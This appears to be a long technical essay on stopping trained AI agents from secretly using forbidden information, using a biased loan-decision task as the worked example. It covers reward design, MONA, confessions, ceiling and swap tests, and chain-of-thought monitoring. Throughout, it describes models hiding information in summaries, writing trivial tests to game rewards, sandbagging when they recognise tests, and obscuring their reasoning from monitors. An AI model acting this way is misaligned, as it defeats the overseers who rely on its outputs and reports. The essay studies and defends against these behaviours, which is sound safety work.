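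The gap did not reveal the use of nationality because other readers could pick up the summaries' tone as well as the trained model could. If a gap penalty affected this sender at all, it would make the slant easier to read. That might help a human reviewer, but the decisions would be just as prejudiced.

The nationality question missed it for a different reason. The recorded decisions coincide with nationality, so a reader who predicts the decisions with 88% accuracy also predicts nationality with 88% accuracy. If half the applicants are Welsh, this takes at least 0.47 bits of information about nationality. Cash flow supplies 0.12, so the summaries must have supplied at least 0.35. The models missed this information because they had not been told that an unfavourable tone meant an English applicant. A decoder trained on labelled summaries could probably learn the connection, so this is another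 case of a weak decoder.

A better decoder wouldn't always solve the problem. Suppose there are 20 equally common nationalities and the biased record favours ten of them. A summary that reveals only whether the applicant belongs to the favoured ten raises the chance of guessing the nationality from 5% to 10%, but the chance of predicting the record from 50% to 100%. A test for nationality would detect only a small leak, even though the summary reveals everything about nationality that affects the decision.

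The negative gap implies that the Sentinel's benefit was about 22 points, so without the summary the Sentinel scored about 66% and the receiver about 77%. The Sentinel gained more only because it started lower. The receiver's 77% is above the 70% that the permitted facts should allow, so either the figures contain some sampling error or the edited applications still held clues. If the Sentinel had reached only 80% with the summary, its benefit would have been 14 points and the gap would still have been negative, even though the receiver would have finished 8 points ahead. A designer should therefore compare the two models' final scores as well as their benefits.

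Whether a route counts as public can depend on the Sentinel. One of the six planted conventions gave a favourable or unfavourable reading of the applicant's education and occupation. The Sentinel in that experiment had trained on neutral summaries and scored only 72%, so the convention counted as hidden. In the experiment with tone, an untrained Sentinel scored 88%, matching the receiver. The two experiments used different models and summaries, but a sender's reward should not depend heavily on how the designer prepared the comparison model.

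### What to test instead

The designer should penalise the summary by how much it improves prediction of the recorded answer beyond what the permitted facts allow, regardless of who can read the summary. The agent earns reward by matching the recorded answer, so using nationality can raise its reward only if nationality helps to predict that answer.

A fair comparison needs more than a blank page in place of the summary. A good summary can make permitted facts easier to use, for example by subtracting expenses from income, and a decoder may predict better with that help even if the sender ignored nationality. So the comparison should be a summary of the same application with nationality removed, written by a model that never saw it. The test then has four steps:

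1. Train a decoder to predict the recorded answer from the permitted facts and the agent's summary.
2. Train another to predict it from the permitted facts and the comparison summary.
3. Score both on applications that neither has seen.
4. Penalise the agent for any improvement in the score.

The designer should run this with both the receiver and a newly trained outside model as decoders, because a private code may be readable only to the receiver. Penalising the larger improvement covers both private and public routes. As the Twitter experiments showed, the outside decoder needs replacing during training, and the final check should use one that the agent has never trained against.

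The score should use the decoder's probabilities instead of its accuracy, because accuracy can miss information that the decisions reveal. The decisions of the agent that accepts a random 70% of Welsh applicants and 30% of English ones don't raise a decoder's accuracy above the 70% that cash flow already gives, but they do improve the decoder's probabilities by 0.10 bits per application.

This test still depends on the list of permitted facts. If the designer leaves employment history off the list and out of the comparison summaries, a sender that describes it honestly will be penalised for helping the receiver. Removing nationality from real applications is also difficult, and any clue to it left in the comparison summary makes the measured improvement too small.

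The test also misses prejudice that doesn't help the agent match the record. For example, a model might have learned before this training to favour applicants of a third nationality, whom the lender had treated no differently from others. Swapping the nationality on the form would reveal that preference.

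## Removing the reason to hide

Penalties on text, outcomes, decisions and messages all deduct reward for using the forbidden information but leave it valuable. A designer can also change the incentive itself. In the loan task, hidden use of nationality increases reward because the recorded answers are biased, the sender can see the nationality, and the sender shares in the reward for the decision. Correcting the answers, withholding the nationality or ending the sender's share can each remove the gain. A smaller penalty for use that the agent admits brings use into the open without making it rarer.

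### Correcting the recorded answers

If nationality no longer helps to predict the recorded answers, G is zero and the agent gains nothing by hiding. This is easy to arrange in artificial data. If Farquhar and colleagues restored the 30% of answers they reversed, an agent that decides by cash flow would match every answer, while one that decides by nationality would match only 70%. Abstaining would then earn the most reward even with no penalty.

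A real lender has no unbiased copy of the answers, so it must first estimate how biased they are. It can train one model to predict the recorded answer from the permitted facts and another to predict it from those facts plus nationality. The difference in their accuracy on new applications is an estimate of G. If the two models disagree on a tenth of 2,500 test applications, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.006, which is small enough to detect a G of 0.05 but not to reliably detect a G of 0.01.

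The lender can then remove nationality from a random sample of old applications and ask reviewers to decide them again. Reviewers make mistakes too, so disagreement with the record doesn't prove bias, but it is good evidence of bias if the changes consistently favor one nationality. In the loan data, reviewers who went by cash flow would overturn 30% of the recorded decisions, in every case either accepting an English applicant who had been rejected or rejecting a Welsh applicant who had been accepted.

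Reviewers will not correct everything. Suppose they correct a random share *k* of the wrong answers. Cash flow and nationality point to different decisions on 30% of applications, and on those the corrected record agrees with nationality with probability 1 − k. For k below one half, using nationality gains the agent

G = 0.30 × (1 − 2k).

At one half, the record is a coin toss wherever the two conflict, so nationality gains the agent nothing.

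That result depends on the corrections being random. Suppose instead that reviewers fix every wrong answer where the applicant's finances are clear, and none in the borderline half of the applications. They still correct half the errors, but an agent can gain 0.15 on average by using nationality on the borderline cases, three times the assumed 0.05 that it loses by hiding. The lender should therefore spend much of its reviewing effort on borderline applications, where reviewers are least certain. The result also assumes that the reward is for accept-or-reject decisions. If the reward scored the agent's stated probabilities, nationality would be useful until reviewers had corrected every error.

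Correction can't help if the information is useful for a reason other than bias. If one nationality really defaulted more often, for reasons that the permitted facts don't capture, an accurate record would preserve G. The lender would then need another method, which would give up some accuracy.

Farquhar and colleagues call this general kind of repair *patching*: noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward so that it no longer favours that behaviour. They point out that patching works only if someone can recognise the behaviour as bad and the designer can then fix the reward without breaking the agent. For example, a lender that audits its record for nationality may never think to audit it for the applicant's home district.

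### Withholding the information

A program that deletes nationality before the agent reads the application also brings G to zero, as long as nothing else on the form reveals nationality. The loan data effectively meet this condition, because cash flow is the only remaining fact that helps predict the answer.

On a real form, the agent may be able to infer nationality from the other facts. If its inference is right with probability *q*, and its errors are unrelated to cash flow, then following the inference matches a share *q* of the answers. Following cash flow matches 0.70, so G is *q* − 0.70, or zero if *q* is below 0.70. This is why leaving birthplace on the form, which agreed with nationality 95% of the time, left a gain of 0.25.

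A single clue that is right 70% of the time therefore doesn't help the agent, but two such clues do if they err independently. An agent that follows the majority of the two clues and cash flow matches 78% of the answers, so G is about 0.08, still more than the 0.05 lost by hiding. A redactor that removes the obvious giveaways but leaves several weak ones may not remove the incentive. The lender can check by training a model on the redacted applications and testing whether it predicts the recorded answer more accurately than the permitted facts alone do.

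The choice of redactor also matters. In the loan task, the sender was supposed to leave out nationality but also gained from accurate decisions. A fixed program or model that never learns from the decisions has no such incentive to reveal nationality, but it can still make mistakes. If it leaves nationality visible on 5% of applications, the agent's average gain falls to 0.015, although nationality is worth as much as before on those applications.

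A lender that needs nationality to check identity documents can give that check to one team or model and the credit decision to another, and pass only "verified" or "not verified" between them. This greatly limits what the check can reveal, but a single yes-or-no message can still distinguish two nationalities. The separation is therefore only safe if the team or model doing the check gets no reward that depends on the credit decision.

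### Ending the sender's share of the reward

The same principle can apply inside a single agent. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation *s* learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected reward from all later steps.

Farquhar and colleagues propose *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA), in which the agent maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

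Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step, and the approval, rᴬ, is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The optimisation is myopic because later rewards don't count towards the step. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer looks ahead, but they have to judge the step without seeing its outcome. The researchers implemented this by splitting each two-step loan episode into two one-step episodes and applying their usual training method to each.

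The sender's reward is then only the monitor's rating of the summary. The next table shows the sender's average reward with the earlier alarm rates and a penalty of 0.5.

| What the sender writes for | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Open use | G − dF = −0.175 | −dF = −0.475 |
| Hidden use | G − c − hF = 0.24 | −hF = −0.010 |
| Abstention | −fF = −0.005 | −fF = −0.005 |

G and c no longer appear on the sender's side. The sender now gains nothing from hidden use, so a summary that conveys nationality has no advantage over a neutral one. The monitor no longer needs to tell the two summaries apart, which it still can't do reliably.

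The researchers prove a general version of this with causal influence diagrams. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. Ordinary training creates such a chain from the summary, through the loan decision, to the reward for matching. MONA leaves the reward for matching out of the sender's objective, which breaks the chain.

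The MONA agent, the comparison agent in the loan experiment, had an average score of about 0.4, which means it matched 70% of answers. That was roughly the best possible score without using nationality, and it barely changed when the researchers swapped the nationalities. Both agents received the same ratings and recorded answers and differed only in which step received credit for which reward, so the improvement didn't depend on a better monitor.

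The receiver still earned reward for matching the biased record, so nationality remained useful to it. If the sender happened to leave a trace of nationality in its summaries, the receiver could learn to use it. MONA only ensures that training doesn't encourage the sender to leave more. Since one model served as both sender and receiver, training the receiver might also have changed how the model wrote summaries. The small effect of changing the nationality suggests that neither problem was serious in these runs.

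A second experiment offers some evidence that the method is useful beyond the loan task. A model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and earned high rewards for code that did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code. These results are averages over ten runs of each method.

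In one experiment, MONA removed a bad strategy that an agent had already learned, so it can do more than keep agents from discovering such strategies. The researchers used a small grid world where an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. They started with an agent that always did so, and MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent. But the approval in that experiment was higher for the desired behaviour. In the loan task, the monitor rates hidden use and abstention almost equally, so MONA would probably do little to reform a sender that had already learned to convey nationality. It seems safer to apply MONA from the start of training.

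### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA works only on strategies that need more than one step. If a single step reads the application and makes the decision, the whole gain from using nationality falls within that step, and MONA changes nothing. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that writes its code to recognise the expected tests and return the right outputs. They advise designers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

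The overseer's approval can also reintroduce the incentive. This happened in the run that scored each summary by a frozen model's decisions, where the sender learned to convey nationality despite training with MONA. The overseer has to base approval on whether the summary seems good, not on the actual result.

Basing approval on a prediction can still reward hiding information if the predictor can detect what is hidden. The researchers imagine an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market for how well each summary will do. Traders might notice that a summary conveys nationality and bet on a high score, so the overseer would unknowingly reward the hidden use. A sender also has a reason to write whatever the approving person or model will rate highly.

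Performance may also suffer. The researchers prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval is ideal, but a real overseer will miss the value of some good actions. For example, an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In the loan task, the fall from 100% to 70% is what the lender wants. But the only approval in that experiment was the nationality rating, so nothing rewarded the sender for a clear or complete summary. A lender who trained for longer would probably need to add a rating for usefulness.

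The researchers don't claim that MONA is a guarantee, because an agent could still find a multi-step strategy by accident or carry over a habit from earlier training. In early 2025 they thought most systems didn't need MONA and preferred better monitoring, except where designers can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. A lender with a legal duty not to discriminate may well be in that position.

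### Charging less for admitted use

Suppose a designer lets the agent admit that it used nationality and charges it an amount *a* for doing so, instead of the penalty F. Admitted use then earns G − a. Two comparisons determine what the agent will do:

- Admitting beats hiding when G − a > G − c − hF, or a < c + hF.
- Admitted use beats abstention when G − a > −fF, or a < G + fF.

With the loan numbers and a penalty of 0.5, the agent admits using the forbidden information only if the charge is below 0.06, but it prefers abstaining to admitted use only if the charge is above 0.305.

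| Charge for admitting (a) | Admitted use | Hidden use | Abstention | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.005 | Admitted use |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.005 | Admitted use |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.005 | Hidden use |
| 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.24 | −0.005 | Hidden use |

No charge for admitting use makes abstention the best behaviour. The charge would have to be below c + hF for admitting to beat hiding, and above G + fF for abstaining to beat admitting. Both are possible only if F exceeds (G − c)/(h − f), or 25, and above that penalty abstention already beats hidden use without an option to admit. An admission charge can therefore help the designer learn about use, but it can't prevent use that the penalty failed to prevent.

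Economists have studied the same arrangement in law enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added voluntary reporting to the standard model of fines and detection. They found that it saves the authority the effort of detecting people who report themselves, and that those people face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one. Certainty matters less for an agent that training adjusts according to average reward, but the saving in detection effort carries over well. At a charge just below 0.06, admitted use earns about 0.24, the same as hidden use did before, so the lender learns what the agent is doing without making nationality any more attractive to use.

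Setting the charge so precisely requires knowing c and h. Both may fall as the agent gets better at hiding, which would lower the highest workable charge. A charge of zero is the cautious choice, but it raises the reward for using nationality from 0.24 to 0.30.

The lender also has to count indirect penalties. If it cancels every decision the agent admits to and withholds the reward, the agent loses the full 0.30, so it does better to hide. During training, the lender therefore has to let the agent keep that reward. After training, the lender can safely reverse the decisions the agent admits to, as long as the reversals don't affect the rewards in a later round.

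### Training models to confess

The method in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) amounts to setting *a* to zero. After answering, the model is told in a further message to write a confession in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward it gained by cheating and can earn more by admitting it.

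OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of its answers. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. If it did so in half of its answers, that share would be about 9%.

The scorer of a confession can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessing honestly is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of getting a cheat past the tests, so cheating has the higher expected reward. A false denial might also have a 50% chance of fooling the scorer, but the model can often prove that it cheated by pointing to the relevant line of code.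 If the scorer accepts that proof more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than denying.

One experiment supports this. The same weak model judged both the answers and the confessions on a task that required sentences of exact lengths. The judge was bad at counting, and the model being trained learned to mislead it about the answers. But the trained model's confessions became more accurate, until it confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the rule.

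The argument is much weaker for hidden use of nationality. A scorer can easily point out a sentence of the wrong length, but it may find nothing recognisable in a summary that conveys nationality. If the scorer missed 98% of hidden use, as the monitor in the worked example does, a false denial would almost always succeed. Accepting every admission without proof would encourage agents that had abstained to confess falsely. The lender could check a confession by changing the nationality and running the application again, but if the decision changed, it could penalise that directly without needing a confession.

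The model may also not know it has anything to confess. OpenAI reports that nearly all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. Training can produce hidden use that the model doesn't represent as breaking a rule, so a model could deny the use and be sincere, if that word applies to models.

The January follow-up compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved round of training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to state plainly that its behaviour had made it fail an objective. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which a model has a reason to answer wrongly on purpose because a high score would prevent its release. In most of the apparent failures, the trained model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say why. For a lender this would be a serious omission,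 since a rejection is only objectionable if nationality was the reason.

Barak and colleagues also tested whether a monitor does better with a model's confession or with its written reasoning. Some of their tests, the closest to the loan problem, measured whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer. The monitor often did worse with the confession, although confessions helped in some cases. The researchers add that a model may answer questions honestly but leave out things nobody thought to ask about.

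Evidence on how well models can report about themselves is mixed. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in situations described abstractly. When asked directly, the models made predictions that had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour, and they understated their harmful behaviour. Indirect questions worked slightly better, but the models seemed to know mostly about AI assistants in general. This result doesn't contradict the confession experiments, because these models were forecasting and had no special training in honesty. But it suggests that a lender shouldn't rely on asking an untrained agent whether nationality affects its decisions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites more encouraging evidence, including work that found causal links between models' self-reports and their internal states. It also cites another method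 in which training models to admit factual mistakes led them to admit hidden objectives as well.

The same paper also proposes separating the confession from the answer by training honesty into an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and switching the adapter off while the model produces its main answer. Honesty training then can't affect that answer. In OpenAI's method, the two rewards are separate but the weights are shared, so learning to confess could in principle change how the model does the task.

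### Training models to mention a cue

Another approach teaches the model to disclose forbidden information in its reasoning before training it with a reward that encourages using that information. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to wrong answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. They found cases where a cue had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer, had another model edit the reasoning to acknowledge the cue, and trained Llama on the edited versions. This stage covered two kinds of cue.

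They then trained the model with a reward for following the cues. They compared it with an untreated model and with one that had first gone through consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore cues. The table gives averages over five kinds of cue that the preparatory training had not included.

| Preparation | Mentions the cue when influenced, before reward training | After reward training | Undetected cue use after reward training |
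|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Training to mention cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

Undetected use is the rate of cue use multiplied by the share of cases in which the model doesn't mention the cue. All three models followed the cues almost every time by the end, so the whole difference in undetected use comes from how often they mentioned them.

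The middle row fills a gap in the evidence on consistency training, because ignoring the cue now lost the model reward. Before reward training, the model trained to ignore cues had the lowest undetected use, at 2.5%, compared with 6% for the model trained to mention them. The reward then taught it to follow the cues anyway, and it did so almost silently. A designer shouldn't expect training in abstention to last if the next stage of training pays for use. (The researchers stopped the consistency training before the reward training began. A swap penalty that stayed in the reward might have had a different result.)

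The payoff formulas help explain why the preparation mattered so much. This reward contained no monitor, so F and a were both zero. The model lost nothing by mentioning the cue and could keep whichever way of using cues it had started with. The experiment therefore doesn't show that disclosure would survive a penalty. Turpin and colleagues warn against training on the monitor's verdicts because doing so could teach the model to conceal its use of the cue.

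The 94% figure also needs some caution, because towards the end the model claimed to be following a cue almost every time, and this was correct only because it almost always was. A lender would want the agent to distinguish the decisions that depended on nationality from those that didn't. The model's average accuracy across the two kinds of case peaked at 77% partway through reward training and fell to 57% by the end, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate run, the researchers left three kinds of cue out of the reward training. Undetected use of those cues was 15%, compared with 63% for the untreated model. That is a substantial improvement, though all the cues were fairly similar and the researchers tested only one small model.

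### What each change requires

| Change | Effect on the payoffs | What the designer must know | What the designer must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the recorded answers | Lowers G, to zero if complete | Which answers are biased, including the borderline ones | The data or the formula that defines the reward |
| Withhold the information | Lowers G to what the remaining clues are worth | Which other facts reveal it | Everything the agent can read |
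| Train with MONA | Removes G and c from the sender's reward | What a useful message looks like before seeing its result | Which step gets credit for which reward |
| Charge less for admitted use | Adds a fourth option worth G − a | Whether an admission is true, and roughly what hiding costs the agent | Every consequence of admitting during training |

Correcting the answers is best where possible, because the agent can then do the task as well as it can and nobody has to watch for misuse. But it also requires the most knowledge. MONA requires the least knowledge of the forbidden information, since the designer doesn't have to find the biased answers, list the clues or recognise hidden use, but it only helps where a separate step has to pass the information on.

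Admissions are most useful for finding what to correct. Turpin and colleagues suggest using them to identify flaws in a reward before training the model again. A lender could train a trial agent with no penalty for admitting, then have reviewers examine the recorded answers for the decisions it attributes to nationality. It should then train a new agent on the corrected record. If it kept the trial agent and started penalising admissions instead, any penalty above 0.06 would make hiding the better option again.

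## Testing whether a trained agent abstains or hides

Whichever reward a lender chooses, it must decide whether to trust the trained agent. A lack of alarms from the monitor is weak evidence of abstention, because abstention and successful hiding both produce clean summaries. In the worked example, a summary raises no alarm 99% of the time if the agent abstains and 98% of the time if it hides its use of nationality. Even a hundred clean summaries in a row would favour abstention by less than three to one, and the lender could calculate this only if it knew both rates. The lender therefore needs tests that examine something other than what the monitor in the reward examines.

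### Keeping some tests out of training

Once a test's result feeds into the reward, training favours any behaviour that passes the test, including undetected use of forbidden information. The lender should therefore keep at least one test out of the reward. For example, if it trained the agent with a swap penalty on nationality, it would learn little from more nationality swaps. It would learn more by also changing birthplace, or by comparing the agent's accuracy with the accuracy achievable from the permitted facts alone.

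Choosing among finished runs by their test results also selects for agents that evade the test. Suppose every run produces an agent that hides its use of nationality, and a test catches 90% of such agents. A lender that retrains until an agent passes has a 52% chance of accepting one that hides within seven runs and an 88% chance within twenty. This selection is much weaker than that from a reward, since picking one run out of eight can convey at most three bits of information about the test, while training scores many thousands of responses. But the effect builds up if the lender also adjusts the training settings after each failure. A sensible precaution is to use one set of tests to choose among runs and another, only once, for the final decision.

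Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how accidental pressure of this kind can mislead a developer. Training a model on staged temptations may teach it to recognise them, and selecting against the reward hacking that developers notice may leave the kinds they don't.

### Comparing accuracy with the permitted ceiling

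The easiest test is to check whether the agent is more accurate than the permitted information allows. The lender removes nationality from the applications, trains a second model on the redacted versions and measures its accuracy on new cases. That accuracy is an estimate of the highest an agent could reach while abstaining from using nationality.

Suppose the ceiling is 70% and the agent matches 450 of 500 new answers, or 90%. If its true accuracy were 70%, the standard error on 500 cases would be

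√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) = 0.0205.

The excess of 0.20 is almost ten standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. This holds even if the lender estimated the ceiling from only 500 other cases, because the excess would still be about eight standard errors after including the uncertainty in that estimate.

Occasional use is harder to detect. An agent that uses nationality in a tenth of its decisions averages 73%, which is only 1.5 standard errors above the ceiling on 500 cases. The lender would need about 1,400 cases for an 80% chance of detecting this use with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

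A poorly trained comparison model makes the estimated ceiling too low, so an honest agent that makes better use of income and expenses appears to have used nationality. Clues left in the redacted applications make the ceiling too high. For instance, two leftover clues that are each right 70% of the time can raise the measured ceiling to 78%, and an agent that gained eight points from nationality would pass. The lender should start the comparison model from the same base as the agent, give it as much training, and check the redacted text for clues.

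If an agent's accuracy is above a sound ceiling, it is getting information from somewhere it shouldn't. An agent that uses nationality can still score at the ceiling if its other mistakes cancel the gain, so a score at the ceiling doesn't show that the agent abstains.

### Swapping nationality and training a fresh decoder

The swap test comes next because it can detect use that doesn't improve accuracy. The lender changes the nationality on each application, reruns the whole system and counts the decisions that change. If the agent always makes the same decision on the same application, and none of 500 decisions changes, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of the agent's decisions on such applications depend on the stated nationality. This limit is much tighter than the ceiling test's, but it covers only what the lender changed.

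In the last test, the lender trains a new decoder after the agent is finished to predict nationality from the agent's summaries. The lender then compares the decoder's accuracy on new summaries with the accuracy achievable from the permitted facts alone. The decoder should be a different kind of model from the monitor used in the reward, because Wong and colleagues found that judges left out of training can share the weaknesses an agent has learned to exploit. This test comes last because its result is the hardest to interpret. The decoder may find nationality in a summary even if the receiver ignores it, and it may also miss information that is there.

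The next table shows how to read the three results together for the two-step loan agent.

| Accuracy | Decisions after the swap | Fresh decoder | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above ceiling | Change | Finds nationality | The agent uses nationality, and the summaries convey it |
| Above ceiling | Change | Finds nothing | The agent uses nationality, and the decoder is too weak |
| Above ceiling | Don't change | Finds nationality | The agent uses a substitute such as birthplace, or recognises the edited applications |
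| Above ceiling | Don't change | Finds nothing | The ceiling is too low, or both other tests have missed something |
| At ceiling | Change | Finds nationality | The agent uses nationality without gaining accuracy, through a prejudice the record doesn't share or through offsetting errors |
| At ceiling | Change | Finds nothing | As in the row above, with a weak decoder, or the edits made the applications contradictory |
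| At ceiling | Don't change | Finds nationality | The summaries reveal nationality, but the receiver appears to ignore it |
| At ceiling | Don't change | Finds nothing | The results are consistent with abstention |

If a decision changes in the swap test, the summary must have changed too, because the receiver sees nothing else. A decoder that finds nothing in that case has failed, so its result isn't evidence that the agent abstained.

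The loan model that Anwar and colleagues rewarded for varying its tone shows why the ceiling test should come first. The model was about 90% accurate and the decoders failed to name nationality, which would fit either the second row or the fourth. But the permitted rule reaches only 70% accuracy on that data, so the ceiling isn't too low and the model must have been using nationality.

Even a result that matches the bottom row doesn't rule out some hidden use. An agent that relied on birthplace in one in six decisions would average about 74%. On 500 cases, it would exceed the ceiling by two standard errors only about half the time. It would also pass a test that swaps only nationality, so the lender would be relying on the decoder to detect any use that these checks missed.

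### Paraphrasing the reasoning

Anthropic has used a different test to look for *encoded reasoning*, in which a model's written reasoning helps it through something other than its plain meaning. If the wording or layout carries useful information, rewriting the text should destroy some of it. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) describes the procedure:

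1. Collect 10,000 pieces of correct mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them in a common, standardised style.
3. Train one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies' accuracy on mathematics problems.

The two copies had very similar accuracy, which suggests that encoded reasoning contributed little. With 1,500 answers from each copy, a gap of up to three or four points could have been chance, so the result doesn't rule out a small contribution.

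Two control experiments showed that the written reasoning mattered. The researchers trained copies of the model to answer with no reasoning, or after counting from 1 to 3,000, and both kinds did badly. If they had done well, similar accuracy after paraphrasing would have been little evidence against encoded reasoning, because the model could have solved the problems without any reasoning to encode.

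The researchers trained new copies because rewriting a model's reasoning while it works can distract it. In an exploratory experiment, asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks lowered accuracy by 7%, even without paraphrasing.

The test can mislead in both directions. The two copies could perform equally well even though the reasoning is encoded, because some hidden messages survive paraphrasing, as Anwar and colleagues point out. The copy trained on the originals may also see too few examples to learn the code. A difference could also appear where nothing was encoded, if the paraphraser deletes legitimate steps or writes in a style that is harder to learn from. Anthropic saw signs of this style problem when it paraphrased the reasoning in separate chunks. The style became less consistent and the results got worse, especially for smaller models.

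In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other frontier developer that had publicly reported testing for encoded reasoning. They cite the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as a later report of such testing.

A lender could adapt the method by paraphrasing each summary before the receiver sees it. If accuracy fell from 90% to about 70%, and paraphrasing a neutral model's summaries didn't cause a similar drop, the wording was probably conveying nationality. If accuracy stayed at 90%, the information would have survived the paraphrase, which might well happen if it was carried by a favourable or unfavourable tone. This test therefore can't replace the comparison with the ceiling.

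### Agents that recognise tests

All these tests assume that the agent behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. An agent that recognised a test could abstain only during it, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. To pass the ceiling test, it would have to lower its accuracy to about 70%. Training a loan agent only to match recorded answers doesn't reward this behaviour, but the agent could still acquire it if the lender selects runs by their test results, or have it already from earlier training.

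Recent models often remark that they may be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation based on 54,218 past coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of possibly being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found this awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

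In the simulation, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. OpenAI tried to check how much awareness of being tested affected this result by keeping only the tasks where neither model had voiced such awareness, and the reduction was about 57%. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. If a model reasons about how it will be graded, OpenAI suggests treating the test much like one whose questions leaked into the model's training data.

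Astra can also underperform on purpose without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. OpenAI had instructed it to underperform, so the result doesn't show that it tends to do so on its own. In another evaluation, telling the model that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write much less reasoning, and it then sometimes went undetected. A lender should avoid telling the agent which applications are tests or what the monitor looks for.

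Anwar and colleagues argue that underperforming is harder in a comparison between two models than in an ordinary test. Ignoring the message would look odd, so the receiver has to do about as well as the comparison model, whose ability it may not know. The designer can make this harder by using several comparison models. The ceiling test has a similar advantage if the lender keeps the ceiling secret, because an agent that aims too low will do worse than an honest model trained on redacted applications.

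The lender can also check the agent's training records, because the agent couldn't hold back its accuracy during training without losing reward. If it matched 90% of the answers then but only 70% on new applications of the same kind, either it had memorised training examples or it was behaving differently in the test. If memorisation is the cause, the comparison model's accuracy should also drop between training and new applications. For the swap test, the lender can edit copies of applications the agent has already decided in its ordinary work, so that at least the original decisions were not made under test conditions.

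### How developers keep monitors out of the reward

Developers of reasoning models have a similar reason to keep a monitor out of training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the text a model writes before answering, its *chain of thought*, may reveal things that the reward discourages it from showing in its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. That advantage may disappear if the reward depends on a monitor's verdict on the reasoning. OpenAI therefore proposed in 2025 that developers train only against monitors that see the output and not the reasoning. OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought.

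OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed lapses in keeping models' reasoning hidden from the reward during training. Anthropic accidentally exposed reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. OpenAI found that graders could read the reasoning of several models during part of their training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses.

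OpenAI investigated and concluded that substantial damage was unlikely. Showing the grader the models' reasoning had no easily measured effect on its scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but points out that the evidence can't exclude rare effects. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of the affected responses, and the grader gave lower scores only to those that mentioned it. Training might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its average scores. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be only about 15 responses per million overall.

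Developers can look for such errors directly. Redwood Research suggests a swap test on the reward itself: change only the reasoning in a sample of responses and check whether the reward changes. It also suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward model receives. If 8% of episodes contain the reasoning, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 1%, so to find rare errors developers need an automated check or a closer look at the parts of training that matter most.

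Withholding the reasoning from graders has not been enough to preserve its value for monitoring. OpenAI earlier reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's, mostly because it is shorter and more often empty. Astra is also much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Astra got better at this during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

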